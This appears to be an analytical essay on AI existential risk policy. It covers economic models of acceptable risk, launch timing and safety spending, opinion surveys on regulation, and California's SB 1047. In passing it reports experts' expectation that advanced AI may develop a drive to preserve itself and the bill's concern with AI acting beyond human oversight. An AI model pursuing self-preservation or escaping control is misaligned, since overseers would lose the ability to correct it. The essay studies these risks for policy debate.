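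A second version of the model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble, taken when people first adopt the AI. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. If γ is 2, the future without AI is worth 325 years of present consumption per person, and the future with AI is worth 342. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of surviving it is above 325/342, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Above that risk, the model favors banning the AI, provided that the ban is permanent and works perfectly. Infinite consumption would raise the value of the future only to 350 years, and the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

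### Longer lives

Medical advances change the result far more than wealth does. Jones supposes that the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2, the future with AI is then worth 458 years of present consumption, and the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

| Highest acceptable one-off risk | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
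|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and lives twice as long | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, extra wealth quickly loses its value, but extra years of life don't. A lower death rate also directly offsets the risk of extinction. Someone who puts that risk at 20% should therefore reject the AI if it brings only growth, but accept it if it also doubles lifespans. For that person, the crux may be how much AI will improve medicine.

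The model attributes all the extra years of life to the risky AI. If safer, more specialised systems could produce many of the same medical advances, the acceptable risk would fall back towards the figures for growth alone. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer, as Jones acknowledges. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. In 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

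### How long to wait

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the dangers of AI, has since modeled when to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously.

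Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them an average of 1,400 more years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases expected years of life whenever the extinction risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would only increase the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60, the limit is 33%.

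Waiting is usually better than either extreme, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. But people go on dying during the delay. The model assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate today is less than one in 100 and rises as people age, so the model probably overstates the cost of a short delay. Let m₀ be the assumed death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and λ the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Expected years of life are highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk is at or below

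(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, λ is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. The waiting times below are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
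| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

The starting risk affects how long to wait but not how much risk to accept at launch. If safety improves by 10% a year, someone who puts the starting risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% should both launch when their estimate falls to 19%. They could agree on that threshold today, although they expect to reach it 13 years apart.

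The best time to launch depends heavily on how long people would live after a successful launch. If success meant 60 more years of life instead of 1,400, the risk low enough to justify launching would fall from 19% to 6.4%, assuming safety progress of 10% a year. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait would then be about 11 years instead of 8 months. Discounting the future by 3% a year also lengthens some delays. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

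Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. Researchers can probably learn more about safety once they can test the finished system, so later versions of the model assume that safety progress is rapid at first and then slows. In one version, the best pause once the system is finished is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% and 6.3 years for 95%. If medicine had by then reduced the ordinary death rate to 1 in 1,400, the longest of these pauses would increase from 6.3 years to about 25. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could push the work towards armies or less careful countries, or never end, and that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

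Some readers still took the paper as support for one. Clark (2026) headed a summary of it in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though the next line mentioned a possible late slowdown. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances (*full speed ahead*).

In the comments on the online version, Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out much of what living people want, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Neither wish appears in a count of their own remaining years. Another critic said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and that the choice of whom to count had settled the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that this was one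 of several moral perspectives worth working out, and didn't claim it was the right one overall. He does discuss concern for relatives in the paper, arguing that people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out their wish to save their parents. That answers part of Kulveit's objection, but not the part about people who don't want humanity to end.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

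A government that accepts AI development still has to decide how much to pay for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives a condition for the best share of income, s:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is how much a person's remaining life is worth, measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 for the average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so a country should spend a little under 2% of its income.

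That estimate is deliberately cautious. In Jones's full model, the effectiveness of spending changes with the amount spent. The baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

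| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |

In Jones's model, spending to reduce risk should be lower both when it works badly, because it achieves little, and when it works very well, because a smaller amount is enough. The model is about money, but its results are also relevant to regulation if the output lost because of a rule counts as spending. Jones compares such spending with the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced activity to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, but doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

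With the other baseline values unchanged, the condition implies that spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 0.24%. On that basis, the median sceptic in the 2023 forecasting study, who put the risk at 0.12%, should spend nothing, while the median concerned participant, who put it at 20%, should spend about 46% of GDP. Both estimates were for 2100, so this calculation assumes that all the risk falls within the decade. But if spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, even the sceptic should spend about 0.9% of GDP a year. A disagreement about whether to spend anything can therefore come from different views of how effective safety work is.

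Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameter values, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, mainly where a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured how much safety a given sum buys. In his *Discussion* of the paper, Danial Lashkari notes the huge uncertainty about its parameters but praises Jones for tackling an important question despite the lack of data.

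### Whether the case needs concern for future generations

Jones's baseline gives no weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley make a similar case using the methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They consider spending $400 billion over a decade to prevent pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. At most $10 billion of it would go to AI, for safety research and governance work.

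Shulman and Thornley assume that the package reduces the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so across 330 million Americans the package saves about 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, still well above the cost. Americans already alive would receive about $517 billion of it, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if later generations are ignored.

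These assumptions are deliberately unfavourable. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, and more usual values for a life and the discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The weakest part of their argument is the size of the reduction, which they defend as plausible but do not measure. They are also much more optimistic than Jones. They start from a risk of 1.85% per decade, so a reduction of 0.1 percentage points removes more than 5% of it. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion spread over ten years removes about 0.5% of the risk. The comparison is rough because Shulman and Thornley's package covers more than AI. They had reason to be optimistic, though, because the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI when they wrote, so the best projects probably still lacked funding.

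The AI part of the package would pass on its own if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. The median sceptic in the 2023 study gave a 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, that is about 0.13% per decade, so the $10 billion would have to eliminate only about 1% of that risk. The share would have to be larger for sceptics who expect the danger to come much later.

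Concern for future generations matters for more expensive measures, such as Shulman and Thornley's example of paying researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even a very small risk. They think such measures would add little safety once governments had funded the cheaper ones, because precautions overlap. If one precaution halves the chance of a dangerous outbreak and another halves the chance that an outbreak becomes catastrophic, the first cuts a total risk of 1% to 0.5%, and the second cuts it by only another 0.25 percentage points. That argument is more convincing for research and monitoring than for a ban, which could remove a danger that cheaper measures leave in place.

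In Jones's spending model, counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share of GDP to spend from 15.8% to 29.5%. In the growth model, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double. The model keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population permanently larger, and all the extra years of life count. Someone who cares a great deal about the distant future could therefore favour a dangerous AI because its medical advances would lengthen lives.

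Counting only people alive today can also make someone more willing to gamble. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk. Bostrom's results follow the same pattern. It is less clear how far the public shares either view. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The figure was 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

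### Which policies depend on the risk estimate

The models become easier to compare if they all use the same two estimates, 0.12% and 20%, as the risk over the coming decade.

| Policy | At 0.12% | At 20% | What else can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse AI that brings 10% growth (Jones, γ = 2) | No | Yes | Doubling lifespans changes the 20% answer to no |
| Delay superintelligence (Bostrom, 10% safety progress a year) | No | 8 months | If success adds only 20 years of life, 11 years at 20% |
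| Spend on safety (Jones's baseline) | Nothing | 46% of GDP | More effective spending justifies about 0.9% of GDP at 0.12% |
| Spend $10 billion on AI safety (Shulman and Thornley) | Yes, if it removes 1.3% of the risk | Yes, if it removes 0.008% | Very little, unless the work is useless |

On this evidence, the risk estimate matters most for expensive restrictions on AI when the AI would make people richer but not let them live much longer. It hardly matters for the $10 billion. If the two people both expected AI to double lifespans and had to choose between using it and never using it, they would also agree, since 20% is below the 29% limit.

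Delay is the hardest case to classify. In Bostrom's main model, the two estimates lead to launch dates only eight months apart, which is small given how far apart the estimates are. If AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, the same two estimates lead to very different policies. Whether the risk estimate is a crux can therefore depend on how much someone expects AI to extend lives, and people arguing about a pause seldom state that expectation.

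### Small probabilities of vast losses

A common objection to calculations like these is that a small probability of an enormous loss shouldn't drive decisions. If the loss is large enough, almost any probability of it will justify almost any sacrifice. Philosophers illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to deliver, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A ban based on a remote chance of extinction may look like the same mistake.

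This objection is strong when the calculation includes trillions of future people, but much weaker when only living people count, because the loss then has a limit. At the earlier figure of $4.4 quadrillion for all American lives, eliminating a risk of 1 in 30 million would be worth about $150 million. That might pay for some research, but it wouldn't come close to justifying a ban. Shulman and Thornley make a closely related complaint, that longtermist arguments demand too much, and their own method avoids the problem.

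They also deny that the probabilities are tiny. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the average American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes at about 1% over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Governments routinely act on smaller dangers. But this reply depends on accepting something like Ord's estimates, and some people doubt that anyone can put a usable probability on AI catastrophe.

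The chance that a policy prevents a catastrophe is smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption, there is a 99.9% chance that their $400 billion prevents no global catastrophe. Most crash barriers never save anyone either, but a country that builds thousands of them can be confident of saving some lives. Extinction can happen only once, so spending to prevent it offers no such confidence. For an individual citizen, though, the two kinds of protection are alike because each slightly reduces the chance of dying. In Jones's growth model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is likewise as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, but Jones notes that many people think the first is worse. If they are right, the acceptable risk is lower than the model implies, and the case for restriction is stronger.

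Small probabilities can distort the case for building AI just as easily. Accepting Bostrom's limit of a 97% risk means preferring a 3% chance of 1,400 more years of life to 40 years without the gamble. In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less and AI would bring infinite consumption, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that many economists prefer values of γ above 1, which limit how much good wealth can do. With no increase in lifespan, the highest acceptable risk then falls to 7.1% if γ is 2 and to 2.6% if γ is 3.

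## What surveys show about risk beliefs and support for regulation

The forecasters in the 2023 study gave careful probabilities but no opinions on particular laws. Opinion surveys cover thousands of people and include questions about policy, but their questions about risk are crude. In most of these surveys, people who see AI as more dangerous want more restriction. But large majorities want some regulation however dangerous they think AI is, so worried people differ from others mainly in what they want the rules to achieve and how strict they want them to be.

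### Choosing between regulatory packages

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war, and picked one from each pair. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. The survey software combined these features at random, so the choices show how much each feature mattered to respondents.

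Whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation mattered most to respondents. They picked about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 points. The gaps for who regulates and at what level were only about 3 points each. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones, which is a problem for any ban that depends on the two countries cooperating.

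Before seeing the proposals, respondents rated AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" to human society. People on the risk side preferred safety to innovation much more strongly than people on the opportunity side. The two groups differed less on who should regulate AI and at what level. This makes sense because fear of AI is an obvious reason to want safety, but it doesn't necessarily lead people to trust a ministry more than a company.

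Lundgren and Tallberg's study can't show whether worried people want stricter rules, because the proposals didn't vary in strictness. They also didn't ask about extinction. Respondents could just as well have taken a "risk to human society" to mean unemployment or police surveillance, especially in a survey about workplaces and policing.

They also asked whether AI requires regulation at all. The average answer was 5.28 out of 7. With other characteristics held constant, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity, about the same as the 0.66-point difference between people with high and low education. People in the middle of the risk scale scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw AI as an opportunity, so support for regulation doesn't rise steadily with perceived risk. Perhaps many people in the middle have no strong opinion about AI or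 its regulation.

### Slowing AI, banning it, or just having rules

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, came closer to measuring strictness. They used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults about slowing AI development and banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI. Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in government, AI companies and AI itself, each additional standard deviation (a measure of how spread out answers are) of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans.

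The larger figure for bans fits the threshold calculation, in which the case for a burdensome rule depends more on the risk estimate than the case for a light one. But the difference is small, and the wording may have exaggerated it. Every question about risk or a ban was a statement to agree with, and some people tend to agree with any statement. The slowdown questions included one reversed statement, which partly corrects for this. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents averaged 4.90 for supporting government regulation that slows AI and 3.40 for opposing it. Consistent answers would add up to 8, but these add up to 8.30, so respondents had a slight tendency to agree with both.

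Extinction was only one of four items in the risk measure, alongside harm to the respondent, to other Americans and to future generations. The average answer to "AI is likely to cause human extinction" was 3.86, just below the midpoint of 4, while average support for banning smarter-than-human AI was 4.66. Some people must therefore have supported the ban more strongly than they agreed that extinction was likely. They may have had other reasons, or they may have thought that even a 5% chance of extinction was far too high, though they wouldn't call it "likely". The survey had no question about the probability of extinction, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

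In Germany, fear of AI seems to affect how strict people want the rules to be much more than whether they want any. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. Their statistical model implies that support was roughly 88% among people who strongly disagreed that they feared AI becoming uncontrollable, and 91% among people who strongly agreed. The two groups differed far more on the European Union's planned AI law, which 48% of the most fearful and 17% of the least fearful thought was not strict enough.

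Cremaschi and colleagues report a sharper contrast. By their measure, fear of losing control explains 87.7% of the variance in opinions of the EU law and 0.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements. The 87.7% seems much too high to describe people's answers, because the paper's reported probabilities imply that this fear explains only about 9% of the variance in whether someone calls the law too lax. The 87.7% probably describes variation in the model's predictions. The contrast remains, but most of the disagreement about the law's strictness must come from something else.

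### Polls from late 2026

Concern about AI has become a much bigger political issue in the United States in the year since Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The poll also found that 86% supported independent safety standards, even if they slowed development.

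These totals don't show how the answers overlap, but they set limits on the overlap. At least 43% of Americans, or 59% of the concerned group, were concerned about survival but did not choose to stop AI, even if everyone who did choose to stop it was concerned. At least 11% of Americans, or 44% of the unconcerned group, supported the safety standards without being concerned, even if everyone who was concerned or had no opinion also supported them. Concern about survival is therefore not enough to make most people want to stop AI, and many people want safety standards without that concern.

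The size of the risk may still matter to these people. Someone can be "very concerned" whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, and the people who want to stop may well have higher estimates than those who want to slow down. To find out, a pollster would have to ask for a number, preferably in more than one format, because wording can have a large effect on the answers, as titotal described.

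Other polls also show that people prefer slowing AI to stopping it, for a mixture of reasons. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, found that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but want to slow its development rather than stop it. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI doing so. A voter who wants to slow AI to save trucking jobs would presumably still want to after hearing that extinction was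 impossible.

### AI experts and a Harvard audience

Members of the public may not have thought much about these questions, so experts' views may fit together differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or jobs in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated nine statements about AI and said when, if ever, people should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists.

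Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and preferred to wait. Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

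Many respondents knew little about AI safety research, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and acquiring resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought that humans can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

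Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. The link is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, their opinions showed no clear change, and the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study barely changed their views after a median of 80 hours of participation.

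In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a Harvard audience a 13-minute talk arguing that superintelligence would threaten human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compared the answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

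The event is weak evidence about policy. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and 96% did afterwards, so agreement had little room to rise. Nobody asked about a pause, and "global priority" is compatible with anything from more research to a worldwide ban.

Neither survey can show how common a view is. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the work. The Harvard audience was self-selected, and about half of its roughly 180 members completed both questionnaires. There was no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The result for the ten experts in the audience comes entirely from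 two of them changing their minds.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think the public debate about extinction is harmful because it draws attention away from damage that AI already does. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of actual risks. The UK House of Lords took a milder position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, but did not rule out a catastrophe. The same article objects, on behalf of poorer countries, that rich countries' focus on extinction increases investment in the digital economy while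 ignoring people who are suffering now. It cites misinformation in Kenya as a harm that has already happened.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say such talk increases hype and investment, makes technology executives more prominent, and helps companies steer the discussion towards future risks. For each of these effects, critics need to show that it happens, that talk of extinction causes it, and that present harms get less attention as a result. For instance, an executive who argues for self-regulation may well delay laws on present harms, but could do so without mentioning extinction.

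*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the critics' charge, that reading about extinction makes individuals less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The three experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

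| Effect of reading extinction headlines | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The increases in the perceived likelihood of immediate harm were not clear either. People in all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

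This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but parliamentary committees have limited time and funding agencies have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

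Where priorities do compete for resources, the dispute seems to be about the size of the risks. Hardly anyone would call extinction risk a distraction from biased hiring software if everyone thought AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone this decade, and hardly anyone would want officials to spend time on it if everyone put the chance at one in a billion. Suppose a regulator can afford one more team, which could either prevent $500 million of fraud or remove 0.001% of the extinction risk. Using the earlier figure of $4.4 quadrillion for all American lives, the extinction work is worth $44 million if the risk is 0.1% and $8.8 billion if it is 20%. The two options are worth the same at a risk of about 1.1%, so agreeing on the risk would settle how to use the team.

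That only works if both sides also agree on how effective the team would be. A critic could accept a 5% risk and still think that officials know how to prosecute fraud but not how to prevent extinction. The objection about poorer countries would remain too, because it concerns who bears the harm and who decides what matters. Agreement on the size of the risks would probably resolve much of the dispute, but I doubt it would satisfy critics whose main complaint is about the power of technology companies.

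### Which comes first, the risk belief or the policy view

A correlation between perceived risk and support for restrictions would appear if the risk belief were a crux, but also if people chose their policy first and fitted their beliefs about risk to it. Someone who dislikes government control may hear that preventing extinction would require monitoring every large data centre, and decide that the danger must be exaggerated. Someone who already wants to restrict technology companies has a reason to find the danger convincing. Neither would change their policy if they learned they were wrong about extinction, even if both sincerely gave it as their reason.

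A third factor could also produce both beliefs, and trust in AI companies is a good candidate. In Bullock and colleagues' data, each standard deviation of additional trust in the companies was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI. That difference fell to 0.14 once the analysis included perceived risk. Distrust may make people think AI is dangerous, which then makes them want to slow it. But calling AI dangerous may also be partly a way of expressing distrust. Both explanations fit these numbers, and Bullock and colleagues say they could not test what causes what. Cremaschi and colleagues' model doesn't settle the direction either, because they assumed from the start that opinions about AI don't affect how people vote.

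Party loyalty seems a weaker explanation, at least outside Germany. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right ideology predicted neither support for regulation nor the preference for safety, and Ortutay and Sanders describe concern about the speed of AI as bipartisan. In Germany, 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters supported legal requirements, a small but real difference. Loyalty to a smaller group, such as a profession or an online community, could matter more among people who argue about AI professionally. Field writes that online debate has turned tribal, with each side using labels like "doomer" and "accelerationist".

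People on each side also offer unflattering explanations of the other's beliefs. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues arguments that speakers make about AI risk. One speaker attributes fear of extinction to men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines, and two attribute public fear to fiction and culture. Others blame complacency and denial for delays in AI safety. If such an explanation is true of someone, it suggests that evidence about AI might not change their estimate, though the estimate could still be right.

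An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing people's risk estimates at random and then asking which laws they support. Hoes and Gilardi came close to doing this. Their second experiment included questions about support for AI policy, but their article reports only how people rated the risks. The effects on those ratings were also small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so any resulting change in policy views might be hard to detect. The reverse experiment would give everyone the same evidence of danger, but tell half that the remedy is a reporting rule and half that it is a worldwide ban. If the group told about the ban gave lower estimates of the risk, at least some of them would be letting the proposed remedy influence their estimates.

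## California's SB 1047: a bill defended without appeal to extinction

Survey questions about slowing or banning AI leave out the details that determine what a law would cost and what it would prevent. With California's Senate Bill 1047, people could argue about a specific proposal. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in February 2024, and both houses passed it in August by about three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its defenders mostly argued that it was worth having whether or not AI could kill everyone.

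### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to versions of those models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) at a cost of more than $10 million.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the plan, though it could remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have 72 hours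 to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General.

The bill counted these as critical harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
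- other harms of comparable severity.

Human extinction would qualify, but so would a cyberattack on the power grid that cost $500 million and killed nobody. The third item covers harm from an AI system that escapes human control, on a scale far smaller than the disasters in the 2023 forecasting study.

The Attorney General could sue over violations that caused harm and seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. The bill also protected employees from retaliation if they reported a dangerous model to the state, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply.

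Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Nathan Calvin, whose Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored it, described the changes in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a podcast debate from August 2024. Legislators had removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges over false statements to the state. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm.

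KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* slightly overstated a change to the bill when it reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The final text still allowed penalties for violations that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also still ask a court to order compliance before any harm had occurred, as the AI company Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to Newsom.

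### The case from misuse

Calvin told KQED that supporters did not need to find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible, only to think that AI could help hackers or foreign states disable infrastructure or build biological weapons. Wiener (2024) also wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that existential risks "are not the focus of this legislation".

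The threshold calculation supports them up to a point. Suppose the bill cost $100 million a year, and the danger was an AI-assisted biological attack that would kill 10,000 people. At $13 million per life, preventing the attack would be worth $130 billion. The bill would then be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.08 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody has measured how much the bill would have reduced any risk. But someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero could still want the bill if they think AI makes such attacks noticeably more likely and that safety plans and liability would help. Someone who puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000 should reject the bill unless they have other reasons to support it.

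Some of the bill's most prominent supporters were worried about much worse outcomes. VentureBeat describes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as representing researchers who think AI could soon threaten humanity's existence. Yet he and three other professors did not mention extinction when they supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They warned of dangerous weapons and attacks on infrastructure, perhaps within years, and called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

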